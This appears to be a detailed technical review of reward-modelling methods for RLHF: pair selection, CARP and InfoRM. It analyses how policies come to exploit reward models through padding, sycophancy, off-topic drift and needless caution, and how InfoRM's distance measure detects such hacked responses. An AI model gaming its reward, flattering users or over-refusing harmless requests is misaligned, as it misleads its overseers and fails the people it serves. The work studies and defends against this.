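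Mao and colleagues first tested the method on two altered versions of SHP, using a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and averaging over three runs. For the length-biased version, they kept every pair in which people chose the longer response and added a quarter as many pairs in which people chose the shorter one. Standard training on this data averaged 50.6% on RewardBench, and the new method averaged 55.8%. The standard deviation between runs was about 1 point.

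Measurements of d during training suggest that it captures length bias, as intended. With standard training, d rose quickly for pairs with a longer chosen response and fell for the others. With selection, d stayed close to 0 for both kinds of pairs while their prompt-related gaps grew.

On RewardBench, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 86.8% on ordinary chat and from 36.4% to 45.1% on safety, but only from 29.8% to 31.1% on the harder chat items. The 1-billion-parameter model still chose the wrong response on most of the harder items, some of which directly test for context neglect. These results are stronger evidence that the method reduced length bias than that it taught the model to use the prompt.

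The other dataset was the earlier one with contradictory labels and requests about length added. Standard training averaged 46.4% accuracy on it, compared with 52.0% on the unaltered data. The new method reached 51.6%, recovering nearly all of the loss. Most of the recovery came from reasoning items, where accuracy rose from 36.5% to 46.7%.

RewardBench doesn't test whether the model learned to follow the added requests about length. The model could have recovered by using those requests, or by keeping contradictory pairs from distorting its response-only preferences. Measuring accuracy on held-out response pairs, with each pair judged under both the original and the altered prompt, would distinguish these explanations.

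### Larger models and the policies they produce

The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct and used a larger preference dataset. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over three runs.

| Model and training | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, standard | 93% | 50% | 67% | 78% | 72% |
| Llama 8B, selected pairs | 96% | 59% | 81% | 89% | 82% |
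| Mistral 7B, standard | 90% | 49% | 60% | 69% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B, selected pairs | 94% | 56% | 69% | 81% | 75% |

The averages rose by 10 and 9 points, with standard deviations of 1 to 3 points between runs. The method outperformed RRM, the data augmentation approach of Liu and colleagues, which averaged 77% and 70%. Unlike the 1-billion-parameter model, these models improved clearly on the harder chat items, by 9 and 7 points. On the smaller SHP dataset, the averages rose from 63% to 72% for Llama and from 55% to 64% for Mistral.

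The standard baseline was fairly weak, though. In *RLHF Workflow* (2024), the same Llama model, given ordinary Bradley–Terry training on a different mixture of data, averages 84.7% across the four categories, compared with the 82% that Mao and colleagues reached with selection. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) lists several reward models with 8 billion parameters that score between 89% and 94%. Better data can evidently raise scores at least as much as selection does. It is unclear how much selection would add to a model trained on such data, where response-only shortcuts may already be less useful.

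Mao and colleagues also tested policies, using reward models trained on SHP. They applied best-of-N with 4 and 32 samples and, separately, trained a policy with direct preference optimization (DPO). The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with and without length correction.

| Method for the policy | Standard reward model: corrected / raw | Selected pairs: corrected / raw |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.5% / 38.8% | 40.6% / 42.3% |
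| Best-of-4 | 33.2% / 42.5% | 38.5% / 45.0% |
| Best-of-32 | 35.8% / 45.1% | 44.7% / 48.3% |

Selection improved all six figures, and the length-corrected win rates rose two to three times as much as the raw ones. Correcting for length lowered the DPO policy's win rate by 8.3 points with the standard reward model, but by only 1.7 with selection. Length therefore accounted for less of the new policies' success, which fits the results on the length-biased dataset. The lead over RRM was smaller. For DPO, it was only about 1 point after correcting for length, too little to distinguish from variation between runs.

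The DPO policies also answered the two-turn questions in MT-Bench, and a judge model scored their answers out of 10. The average score rose from 7.83 to 8.44 on the first turn and from 6.51 to 8.03 on the second. A follow-up question usually depends on what came before, so we would expect a larger gain on the second turn if the reward model had learned to use more of the context. But a policy that writes less padding could also do better on follow-ups, so this evidence is only suggestive.

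### When the parts do not add up

Mao and colleagues name the additive form as the method's main limitation. A prompt can change how much a quality matters without changing which response has more of it. Suppose one response is more accurate than another, and the reward gap between them is 3 for a medical question and 1 for a casual one. The rule gives a prompt-independent gap of d = 2 and prompt-related gaps of 1 and −1. The −1 makes the casual prompt seem to favour the less accurate response, when the prompt only makes accuracy less important.

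Such errors are why Mao and colleagues don't use the prompt-related part directly as a reward. They argue that selecting pairs can still help when the additive form is wrong. In this example, d is at least positive, so it correctly indicates which response the model scores higher overall. Even a perfectly additive model would score responses poorly without its prompt-free part. If it scored coherent text above garbled text by the same margin under every prompt, d would equal that margin and u(x) would be zero.

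Not everything in the prompt-related part is desirable, either. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B to score identical responses under pairs of prompts that differed only in a demographic attribute. The scores were systematically higher under the white and male versions. A constant difference would depend only on the prompt and cancel from every gap. But the difference also depended on which version of the prompt had produced the response, so the model was giving higher scores to responses tailored to the user's group. That preference would fall in the prompt-related part, and selecting pairs with a small d would not discourage it. The same applies to rewarding agreement with an opinion the user has stated.

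*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* divides the model's internal representation, rather than its score, into two groups of features. The first group is meant to contain what the reward should depend on, and the second is meant to contain irrelevant attributes such as length and sycophancy. The reward is computed only from the first group. Another output layer is trained to predict the reward from the second group, while the features in that group are trained to make the prediction fail. This approach doesn't require the reward to be a sum of two parts, and it can in principle exclude sycophancy even when recognising it requires reading the prompt.

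## Using how well an answer reveals its prompt (CARP)

Selecting training pairs, as Mao and colleagues do, can only use evidence already in the human labels. CARP, a training method from April 2026, adds a second signal by measuring how well one can guess the prompt from the response alone. A response that deals closely with the request contains many clues to the prompt, while compliments and padding would suit almost any request. CARP builds the error of this guess into the Bradley–Terry loss, so the reward model learns to score responses higher when they fit their prompt.

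Responses carry a lot of information about their prompts. *PTP* (2026) describes a model that reads a response backwards and writes out a plausible prompt. The original language model can then test that prompt by answering it. CARP needs only to predict the prompt's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

### How CARP guesses the prompt

CARP first runs the response through Llama-3-8B and takes the internal representation from a middle layer. A sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses such a representation as a few active features out of a very large set, converts it into features u(y). A linear decoder, which consists of a matrix L and an offset b, then predicts the prompt's embedding e(x). The Semantic Alignment Score is the squared error of this prediction:

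s(x, y) = ‖L·u(y) + b − e(x)‖².

Despite the name, a lower score means a better fit.

The CARP team trained the decoder on 20,000 prompts with four responses each, written by people and by language models in various styles. All four responses have the same target, so a quirk in only one of them is little help in predicting that target.

The earlier example about tides shows how this score can depend on the prompt. Suppose the embedding is a single number, −1 when a child asks and 1 when an oceanographer asks, and the decoder makes the guesses below.

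| Response | Decoder's guess | Error, child asking | Error, oceanographer asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple explanation | −0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Technical explanation | 0.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A reward that falls as the error rises would favour the simple explanation for the child and the technical one for the oceanographer. DARM's mutual information term, by contrast, doesn't specify which way the preference should change. But the decoder can help only if the embedding records who is asking. If it records little beyond the topic, both explanations get almost the same error.

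### What the two theorems guarantee

The theory behind CARP treats the representation of a response as the sum of two parts, one determined by the prompt's intent and one by artefacts. The first theorem shows that, with enough training responses, the fitted decoder is with high probability close to the one that artefact-free responses would have produced. The second shows that, also with high probability, the decoder's prediction for a new response is close to what the artefact-free decoder would predict from the intent part alone.

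The main assumptions are that artefacts are independent of the intent, average to zero and are rarely large. The features that reflect the intent must also stand out from the rest by some margin δ, so that artefacts seldom change which features are active. The independence assumption is doubtful for length, because some prompts call for longer answers than others.

The size of the autoencoder makes the guarantees weak in practice. The documentation page *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* gives an expansion factor of 32 for the Llama 3 autoencoder, which means 131,072 features. With m features and artefacts of typical size σ, the theory bounds the probability that artefacts change the active features by

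2m · e^(−δ²/(8σ²)).

To push this bound below 1%, δ has to be about 12 times σ.

The proof of the first theorem also inverts the features' sample covariance matrix, which is impossible with about 80,000 responses because there are fewer responses than features. Gradient descent can train a decoder without the inverse, but the theorem doesn't cover the result. The stated sample-size condition is also too weak because it counts only the total number of responses. A million responses to one prompt could satisfy it, but the decoder would learn nothing about other prompts.

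The second theorem's error bound includes a term proportional to σ√m, which more training data does not reduce. Here √m is 362. Using four responses per prompt can average out artefacts during training, but scoring uses only one response, so its artefacts remain. The theorems give a reason to expect the decoder to concentrate on intent, but they don't show how well this decoder does so.

### Adding the score to the loss

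The team froze the decoder, computed s for every response in 70,000 preference pairs, and trained reward models with

loss = −log σ(Δr + k·Δs),

where Δr and Δs are the chosen response's reward and error minus the rejected response's, and k is a positive weight. The plus sign looks wrong at first, since a larger error for the chosen response lowers the loss. But the errors are fixed numbers, and the network can change only Δr. If the chosen response fits the prompt better, Δs is negative, so Δr has to be larger to reach the same loss. The term therefore acts as a margin that differs from pair to pair. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) also adjusts margins, to capture how far apart two responses are in quality.

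The term also changes how much each pair influences training, because the gradient has size 1 − σ(Δr + k·Δs). At a reward gap of 1, this is 0.27 without the term, 0.50 if k·Δs is −1, and 0.12 if k·Δs is 1. The team's interpretation is that the model should learn more from a label that agrees with the decoder, because it probably reflects real quality, and less from one that conflicts with the decoder, because it may reflect an artefact.

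*Patterning in Practice* (2026) weights the pairs more directly. It estimates how increasing each training pair's weight would change the loss on different parts of RM-Bench, calculates weights from these estimates, and retrains the model. CARP takes its weights from the decoder without measuring whether they reduce a particular bias.

The ideal reward under CARP follows from a substitution. Let f(x, y) = r(x, y) + k·s(x, y). Then Δr + k·Δs is the gap in f, and the loss becomes

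loss = −log σ(Δf),

which is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss for f. If r* is the reward that minimises the ordinary loss, f = r* minimises this one, and therefore

r(x, y) = r*(x, y) − k·s(x, y).

Suppose 80% of annotators prefer one response to another, so the ordinary gap is log 4, or 1.39. If the preferred response fits better and k·Δs is −1, the gap rises to 2.39. If it fits worse and k·Δs is 2, the gap becomes −0.61, so a large k can make the reward model give the higher reward to the response that only 20% of annotators chose.

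*Loose lips sink ships* used similar algebra in 2023 for the opposite purpose. It trained a large reward model together with a small one meant to capture length bias, fitting their combined score to the labels. The small model could then account for the preference for length, so the large one didn't have to. In CARP's loss, the decoder's error takes the place of the length bias, so training treats a preference for poorly fitting responses as a bias to remove from the reward.

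### Why not subtract the score afterwards?

According to this derivation, developers could train an ordinary reward model and subtract k·s from its scores, which would also let them change k without retraining. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) similarly corrects length bias after training, using only a batch of scored examples. Training with the term makes scoring faster, because the reward model learns to account for the decoder's output and developers don't have to run Llama-3-8B, the autoencoder and the decoder on every response that a policy produces.

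The two approaches are equivalent only for a model that can represent any reward and reaches the minimum of the loss. With a finite dataset, a model that orders every pair correctly never reaches a minimum, and a fixed k·Δs matters less as the reward gaps widen. Training in the CARP paper stopped after two passes through the data.

The best weight k for the 9-billion-parameter model was 64,000, which suggests that the trained model was far from the ideal one. In one of the team's examples, an answer to a question about tacos had an error of 0.7713, and a gushing rewrite had 0.7767. If the training scores were on the same scale, this difference would add about 346 to the gap inside the loss. The term would then work almost like a switch, ignoring pairs in which the chosen response fits worse and giving full weight to the others.

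Subtracting k·s after training would not work on that scale, because the decoder's error would outweigh what the reward model had learned from people. The trained CARP model still ranks most benchmark pairs correctly, so either the training scores were much smaller than those in the example, or training ended far from the ideal solution. A baseline that subtracts the score after training, with k tuned separately, would show what training with the term adds, but the team compared CARP only with ordinary training and RRM.

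### Rewrites, and chosen against rejected responses

To test the decoder, the team took 300 preference pairs from RewardBench 2 and rewrote each chosen response to be longer or more sycophantic, without changing its facts. The first column of numbers shows how often the original had a lower error than the rewrite. The second shows how often the chosen response had a lower error than the rejected one.

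| Decoder | Original over rewrite | Chosen over rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 20,000 examples | 79.3% | 48.3% |
| Trained on 80,000 examples | 83.3% | 48.7% |
| Trained on 20,000 prompts, four responses each | 87.7% | 48.7% |
| Dense representation instead of sparse features | 74.7% | 60.0% |

Varied responses to the same prompt helped more than additional ordinary examples. The sparse features mattered most on helpfulness prompts, where accuracy was 51% without them and 86% with them. On maths, every version scored above 90%. The team chose the training epoch that did best on the same test, so the reported 87.7% is probably a little too high.

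This success is hard to reconcile with the theorems' explanation. A decoder that ignored artefacts would make the same guess from an answer and its rewrite, and the test would come out at 50%. The high figure suggests that padding and flattery move the guess further from the prompt. The second theorem does not remove this part of the error, so the score can still penalise padding.

The test also can't rule out that the score just favors shorter text, which would do well on the lengthened rewrites. The team found almost no correlation between the score and response length, but a correlation across many prompts can be close to zero even if adding words raises the error for any one prompt.

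The decoder does no better than guessing at telling chosen responses from rejected ones. It scored 48.7% on 300 pairs, which is indistinguishable from 50% given a standard error of about 3 points. On the 70,000 training pairs, chosen responses had only slightly lower errors than rejected ones. The team regards this as a strength, because the decoder adds a signal that doesn't merely repeat the labels.

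This also weakens the team's explanation of why CARP works. If the decoder agrees with people half the time, its agreement with a label is not by itself evidence that the label is correct. Subtracting a score unrelated to quality from a reward should normally make the reward less accurate.

These results could fit together if the chosen responses in a dataset are more relevant than the rejected ones but also more padded. The decoder would gain accuracy from the difference in relevance and lose it from the difference in padding, and the two effects could cancel. Its score could still improve a reward model that already rewards relevance but gives too much credit for padding. In that case, the improvement should be largest on pairs where the rejected response is more padded, which the team could check.

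The decoder can't replace human judgements of accuracy. The team acknowledges that the score may reward responses that are on topic but false, a problem Li and colleagues also found when they trained on mismatched captions. The team trained and tested CARP mainly on single requests, so it is unclear whether a decoder could recover a requirement stated several turns earlier.

### Results on RewardBench

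The team trained two sizes of Gemma 2, Google's open language model, with and without the term. The table combines their results with the number of pairs that Lambert and colleagues put in each category of RewardBench.

| Category | Pairs | 2B: ordinary / CARP | 9B: ordinary / CARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 97.8% / 96.9% | 96.4% / 94.7% |
| Harder chat | 456 | 54.8% / 59.0% | 63.4% / 68.9% |
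| Safety | 740 | 83.2% / 79.1% | 89.7% / 88.2% |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 66.2% / 71.6% | 82.9% / 89.9% |
| All pairs | 2,985 | 72.46% / 74.54% | 83.22% / 86.83% |

RRM scored slightly higher than CARP with the smaller model (75.5%) and slightly lower with the larger one (85.9%). The team chose k by its results on RewardBench, which favours CARP somewhat, but accuracy with the larger model rose steadily from 83.0% to 86.8% as k went from 4,000 to 64,000, so a lucky choice of k is unlikely to explain the gain.

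The improvement on harder chat is the easiest to explain, because a decoder that guesses the prompt should help detect the rejected responses that answer a different prompt.

However, reasoning accounts for about 100 of the roughly 108 additional pairs that the larger model ranked correctly. The reasoning pairs compare correct code with buggy code, or a human-written maths solution with a wrong one from a language model. A bug barely changes what a program reveals about its prompt, so the decoder is unlikely to be finding the errors. In the 447 maths pairs, the human and machine solutions probably differ in style as well as correctness, and a reward model that gives less credit for style could rank more of them correctly. Separate results for maths and code would test this explanation.

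### Results on rewrites and best-of-8

The team also lengthened chosen responses and compared each lengthened version with a shorter one that had the same content and with another long one that drifted from the topic. For a question about the Kardashians' fame, for example, the drifting version adds reflections on social media and collective values.

With ordinary training, the larger model preferred the on-topic version to the drifting one 50.0% of the time, no better than chance. CARP raised this to 64.2%. Among the smaller models, the figure rose from 39.8% to 56.4%.

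When comparing longer and shorter versions of the same content, the model's reported accuracy rose from 24.6% to 48.0% with CARP. Since 50% would mean no length bias, CARP removed most of the bias, whichever version the figure counts as the winner. If it counts wins for the longer version, as the labels suggest, the ordinary model strongly preferred shorter text, which is the opposite of the usual bias. CARP would then have moved the model towards longer text, even though its decoder favours the unpadded original. If the figure counts wins for the shorter version, the ordinary model had the usual preference for longer text, and CARP moved it towards shorter text, as its decoder favours.

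CARP had a small effect on a policy's output. The team used reward models trained with and without CARP to pick the best of eight responses to each AlpacaEval 2 prompt, then compared the selected responses with GPT-4's answers. The raw win rate was 40.99% with either reward model. With CARP, the average length fell from 1,667 to 1,611 characters, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 48.31% to 49.94%. Winning equally often with responses 3% shorter is a modest improvement, but with 805 prompts the 1.6-point rise is about as large as the sampling error. The team didn't train a policy on CARP's rewards with reinforcement learning, which would exploit any remaining flaws more thoroughly than choosing among eight samples does.

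### Fidelity to the prompt and refusing harmful requests

Safety accuracy fell by 4.2 points in the smaller model and 1.5 points in the larger one. The larger model's drop is only 11 pairs, but the smaller model's accuracy fell with every increase in k, from 83.2% without the term to 77.4% at the largest weight.

CARP favours responses that reflect the request, which puts good responses to harmful requests at a disadvantage because they depart from it. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" would suit thousands of prompts, so the decoder can only guess something close to an average prompt. Detailed instructions for the harmful act reveal the request very well. Suppose people's labels support a reward gap of 2 in favour of the refusal, but the decoder's larger error on the refusal makes k·Δs equal to 3. The ideal CARP gap is then 2 − 3 = −1, so the reward model prefers the harmful instructions.

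The team added a threshold that switches off the term in extreme cases of this kind. A threshold of 0.005 affected about 7% of the training data. In the smaller model, it raised safety accuracy from 78.0% to 79.1%, a gain of eight pairs, which is still well below the 83.2% of ordinary training. A threshold of 1.0 gave 65.7%. If the threshold applies to differences between errors, which are typically tiny, a setting of 1.0 should almost never take effect, and accuracy should match the 78.0% of the run without a threshold. It was 12 points lower, so it is hard to know what the threshold does or whether the small gain at 0.005 is real.

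Less abrupt refusals would reduce the conflict. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as its safety policy allows. When asked for the exact current and wiring to ignite a pyrotechnic charge, GPT-5 declined to give the figures but named what it was withholding, pointed to professional standards, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier. This answer reveals much more of its prompt than a bare refusal, so CARP's term should penalise it less. In a controlled comparison, models trained this way responded more safely to ambiguous requests than models trained to refuse, and about as safely to openly malicious ones.

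Yuan and colleagues multiply a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1, so a clearly unsafe response gets zero however helpful it is. CARP's ideal reward is a sum, so a response that fits a harmful request closely enough can make up for a low safety score.

Some conflict would remain even with better refusals. The rubrics for AI judges in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) penalise long refusals that restate risky content, as well as replies that echo offensive language. By those standards, a good refusal sometimes has to reveal less about its prompt.

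Fidelity to the prompt can also help with safety when the request is harmless. Of RewardBench's 740 safety pairs, 490 favour a refusal and 250 favour answering a harmless question that contains alarming words. CARP's term should lower the score on the first group and raise it on the second, so the loss on refusals could be larger than the overall safety score suggests.

Safety training often makes models wrongly refuse harmless requests. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, train a policy with rewards for safe final answers to harmful prompts and helpful answers to harmless ones. CARP could make a similar distinction by applying its term only to harmless prompts, but developers would then need labels for harmful intent, which the threshold is meant to make unnecessary.

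## Compressing what the reward model represents (InfoRM)

CARP gives the reward model an extra signal about how well a response fits its prompt, whereas InfoRM removes information by adding noise between the language model that reads the text and the small network that outputs the score. The loss includes a penalty for information that passes through, so only information that improves the model's predictions enough to offset the penalty gets through. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced the method for reward models in *InfoRM*. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) added a new test for reward hacking and a penalty on the policy.

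### The information bottleneck

An information bottleneck is an internal representation trained to predict one variable while holding as little other information about the input as possible. Let S be the representation, X the prompt, Y the response and W the preference label. InfoRM aims to maximise

I(S; W) − β · I(X, Y; S | W).

The first term favours information that predicts the label. The second penalises any further information about the text, with β setting the strength of the penalty. If annotators choose answers for their correctness, S should record correctness and drop the topic, the tone and the opening phrase.

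These quantities are too hard to compute exactly, so InfoRM trains on a bound. For each prompt and response, the language model outputs a list of means m and a list of noise levels v, typically 128 of each. The representation is s = m + v · ε, where ε is fresh Gaussian noise, and a small network g turns s into the reward. The loss for one preference pair is

loss = −log σ( g(s⁺) − g(s⁻) ) + β · (K⁺ + K⁻), where K = ½ · Σⱼ (mⱼ² + vⱼ² − 1 − ln vⱼ²).

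K is the KL divergence between the distribution of s for that text and a standard Gaussian prior. The KL penalty on a policy uses the same measure, but K limits what the reward model represents.

A dimension with m = 0 and v = 1 has no penalty and is pure noise, with the same distribution for every text. With m = 2 and v = 0.5, the dimension carries a clear signal and has a penalty of 2.32 nats, which adds 0.23 to the loss if β is 0.1. As β rises, dimensions revert to noise if their weighted penalty exceeds the amount they take off the preference term. At β = 0, the network can shrink the noise towards zero, which is equivalent to ordinary training. If β is very large, every text gets the same representation and the model can't rank them. Miao and colleagues tried 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and 0.1 produced the best policy.

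### Results in simulation and with human preferences

Miao and colleagues began their 2024 experiments with a simulation in which a 7-billion-parameter reward model, instead of a human, labelled the preference data. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. They trained smaller reward models on this data, then used those models' scores to train a 1.4-billion-parameter policy.

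With a standard reward model, the learned reward kept rising while the simulated judge's score eventually fell, the usual sign of reward hacking. With InfoRM, both kept rising. A KL penalty on the policy also made the standard model more stable, but penalty weights above 0.001 limited the final score, and no weight tested matched InfoRM.

They then trained 7-billion-parameter models on human preferences and had GPT-4 compare the policies' responses. The InfoRM policy beat the one trained with a standard reward model by 54.5% to 12.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, with the rest tied, and by 70.4% to 11.6% on summarisation. When the standard model's policy was trained with a KL penalty, InfoRM's lead on helpfulness narrowed to 49.0% against 19.5%.

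The reward models themselves differ much less. In the extended paper, InfoRM raised accuracy on RewardBench by 1.2 to 3.8 points across four base models, but on RM-Bench by only 0.4 to 1.2. RM-Bench varies style separately from correctness, so a method that mainly removed style should have gained more there. The benefit seems to appear mostly once a policy is optimized against the reward model. Policies trained with InfoRM also wrote considerably shorter responses, which Miao and colleagues take as evidence that compression removes length bias.

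### Detecting hacked responses

InfoRM's representation doubles as a detector. The test compares the policy's responses with those the model gave before reinforcement learning, which form a fairly compact cluster in the 128-dimensional space. Miao and colleagues measure how far a new response lies from that cluster with the Mahalanobis distance,

D(s) = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) ),

where μ is the cluster's mean and Σ its covariance matrix, which records how widely the responses spread in each direction. The formula counts distance in standard deviations. Suppose the cluster has two uncorrelated dimensions, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A response 2 units from the mean along the wide dimension has D = 1, and one 2 units away along the narrow dimension has D = 4.

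To identify hacked responses, the researchers gave GPT-4 each prompt and response and asked whether the response was severely repetitive, was needlessly cautious, or strayed far from the query. Responses that met any of these criteria lay much further out in InfoRM's representation than the policy's other responses, and the pattern held for four language models and fifteen datasets. Ordinary Euclidean distance separated the two groups poorly. In a standard reward model's representation, outliers were not a reliable sign of hacking.

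If the original responses follow a Gaussian distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives a cut-off for outliers. In 128 dimensions a typical response has a D of about 11.3, and only 1% exceed 13.0. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of a policy's responses beyond that 1% cut-off. With a standard reward model, MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Stopping when it rose gave a better policy than training to the end with a KL penalty. The 2024 paper used a cruder index based on clusters of outliers, and that index jumped in a similar way between steps 600 and 700 of one run.

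A large distance shows that a response is unusual, not necessarily bad. A policy that learned to give much better answers than its starting model could also move away from the cluster. The link between distance and hacking is empirical and depends on GPT-4's three criteria.

The cluster also pools responses to all prompts. A polite refusal is normal after a harmful request, so a polite refusal of a harmless one could sit near the centre unless the representation encodes the mismatch between prompt and response. The same applies to a sound answer to the wrong question. The published results combine the three criteria, so the outliers could be mostly repetitive text, which is odd under any prompt. Separate results for off-topic responses would show whether the detector catches such mismatches.

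### Turning the distance into a penalty

Information Bottleneck Latent regularization (IBL) subtracts the distance from the reward while the policy trains:

reward used in training = r(x, y) − γ · D(s).

With γ at 0.1, the best value in the paper's tests, a response at D = 20 loses about 0.9 more reward than a typical one. An ordinary KL penalty limits changes in each token's probability, whereas IBL allows any wording whose representation stays close to the original cluster. IBL therefore leaves the policy more room to improve.

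The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred InfoRM with IBL (first number) or the alternative (second number). The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Base model | No penalty, helpfulness | No penalty, harmlessness | KL penalty, helpfulness | KL penalty, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28% / 24% | 39% / 16% | 57% / 13% | 30% / 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 32% / 19% | 42% / 20% | 51% / 16% | 33% / 27% |
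| Qwen2.5-7B | 32% / 28% | 35% / 20% | 51% / 17% | 32% / 28% |
| Llama3-8B | 26% / 21% | 44% / 18% | 62% / 17% | 32% / 26% |

IBL beat the KL penalty by a wide margin on helpfulness prompts, probably mostly because the KL penalty made the InfoRM policy worse. IBL was only slightly better than no penalty at all on those prompts. On harmlessness prompts, the KL penalty seems to have helped, and IBL was only 4 to 6 points ahead of it. The same policy answers both kinds of prompts, so a single KL weight has to suit both, and IBL balances the two better.

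Compression alone did not always beat a standard reward model with a KL penalty. On harmlessness prompts, InfoRM without a policy penalty lost to that combination 37.8% to 29.7% with Qwen2.5-7B and 27.3% to 25.1% with Llama3-8B. Adding IBL reversed both results. IBL also kept MOP low throughout training, but that is weaker evidence because the policy was trained to reduce the distance MOP is based on.

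Miao and colleagues justify the penalty by showing that it matches a form of pessimistic reinforcement learning, which scores each response with the least favourable reward function that is plausible given the preference data. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, this method subtracts more from responses whose features were rare in the data, and under some assumptions the amount subtracted is proportional to D.

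One of those assumptions is that the representations of the chosen and rejected responses are independent with a mean of zero, so their cross terms vanish. But both responses answer the same prompt, so their representations will be correlated if they contain information about it, such as its topic or difficulty. The cross terms vanish only if the average representation is the same for every prompt. The theory therefore fits best when the representation contains little information about the prompt. The proof also assumes a linear reward, whereas InfoRM uses a small nonlinear network. The penalty may still work well despite these mismatches.

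### Why compression might discard the prompt

InfoRM joins the prompt and response into one text before compressing it, and the penalty K is the same whether the information came from the prompt or the response. The objective also treats information as relevant if it helps predict the labels, so length is highly relevant in the invented dataset where the longer response won 80% of the time. For this reason, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) object in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that general compression cannot guarantee that a bias is removed, since no term in the loss constrains the biased attribute.

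The loss also has no term that keeps the model sensitive to the prompt. If each training response occurs with only one prompt, a model that ignores the prompt can again match one that uses it, by giving each response the same means and noise levels. Both terms of the loss are then the same for the two models, so no value of β can favour the one that uses the prompt. The bottleneck limits how much information reaches the final network but not how the language model arrives at that information, so it doesn't penalise a memorised verdict more than a reasoned one.

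So far this shows only that InfoRM neither encourages nor discourages context neglect. Compression may also make context neglect worse, but this is an inference and depends on how often the prompt matters. Suppose one bit per response, or 0.693 nats, records whether the response meets a particular requirement in the prompt. Suppose this decides the preference in a fraction q of the pairs, and the model would have to guess on those pairs without it. Recording the bit for both responses adds at least 2β · 0.693 per pair to the compression penalty and lowers the preference loss by at most q · 0.693 on average. Keeping the bit therefore increases the total loss if q is below 2β, which is 20% at the recommended β of 0.1.

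This threshold is rough. The network could store less information by recording the bit only for prompts that state the requirement, and the bit would be more useful if the shortcut confidently picked the wrong response. Still, the calculation suggests that compression discards rare requirements first, and "answer in one word" is rare in most preference data. Compression should do little harm where many labels depend on the prompt.

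A good representation S must preserve how well the response matches the prompt, but it need not contain the prompt itself. For example, S can record that a response suits its reader without recording who the reader is, just as a lamp that lights when two coins match doesn't show whether they are heads or tails.

The chain rule for mutual information makes the conflict with DARM explicit:

I(X, Y; S) = I(Y; S) + I(X; S | Y).

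InfoRM's KL term penalizes this whole sum. The last part is the information the prompt adds once the response is known, and it is an upper bound on I(X; R | Y), the quantity that DARM is designed to raise. If the two methods were combined, one term would penalize information from the prompt while the other rewarded it. Compressing only I(Y; S) would make more sense, but separating the two parts would, as with DARM, require scoring responses under swapped prompts.

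### Evidence for and against

InfoRM's widest margin in 2024 was on summarisation, where a good response depends heavily on the source text. This makes a severe loss of prompt information unlikely, but a moderate loss is still possible. The policy receives the source text directly, so a reward for short, clear writing might be enough to improve its summaries.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, link reward hacking to responses that become less relevant to the prompt. They penalise a change in the policy's final layer that, according to their theory, limits how relevant responses can be. InfoRM with the penalty beat InfoRM alone 46% to 17% on helpfulness and 44% to 20% on summarisation. The improvement may come from more relevant responses, but a penalty can also help for other reasons.

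*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* provides the most informative outside test of InfoRM, comparing it with the paper's own method, CausalRM. To create an artefact, the researchers put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the chosen responses in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. They added the same phrase to a random 30% of all test responses. Accuracy on held-out data of the same kind fell by 11.4 points for the standard reward model, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM.

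InfoRM is more resistant than we would expect from its objective. When only one response in a training pair had the phrase, that response was the chosen one 94% of the time, so the phrase predicted the label very well. It also took little information to represent. The added noise may stop the model from relying too much on any single feature, which would leave more of the gradient for the others. If so, compression could also help prompt-dependent features by weakening the shortcuts that compete with them.

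On mathematics, by contrast, training with InfoRM lowered the policy's accuracy on the two main test sets from 66.9% to 48.0%. Training with the standard reward model raised it to 67.8%, and training with CausalRM raised it to 74.0%. As training went on, the InfoRM policy increasingly cut its solutions short and left out the box that had to contain the final answer, so the grader often found no answer to check.

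Over-compression is one possible explanation. If nearly all the training solutions had a boxed answer, the box could not help predict which solution was preferred, so a bottleneck would tend to discard that information. The reward would then not drop when the policy stopped boxing its answers. CausalRM also has a bottleneck, but its KL weight is 0.001, while InfoRM's was 0.1. By the rough threshold above, the lower weight would preserve a requirement that mattered in as few as 0.2% of pairs.

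However, CausalRM differs from InfoRM in other ways, and a simpler explanation is that the baseline reward models in this experiment tended to score longer solutions lower, which would also encourage a policy to stop early. Either way, the collapse shows that shorter responses alone are not a sign that compression has worked. The collapse also had little to do with accuracy on preference pairs, where InfoRM was only 1.8 points below the standard model on the same two test sets.

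None of these experiments changes the prompt while holding the responses fixed. The preference reversals in Pitis and colleagues' RPR dataset would allow this. Researchers could mix them into ordinary preference data at 1%, 5%, 20% or 50% of the pairs and train InfoRM on each mixture with β ranging from 0 to 1. They could then measure accuracy separately on held-out reversals and on pairs where one response is better in any context.

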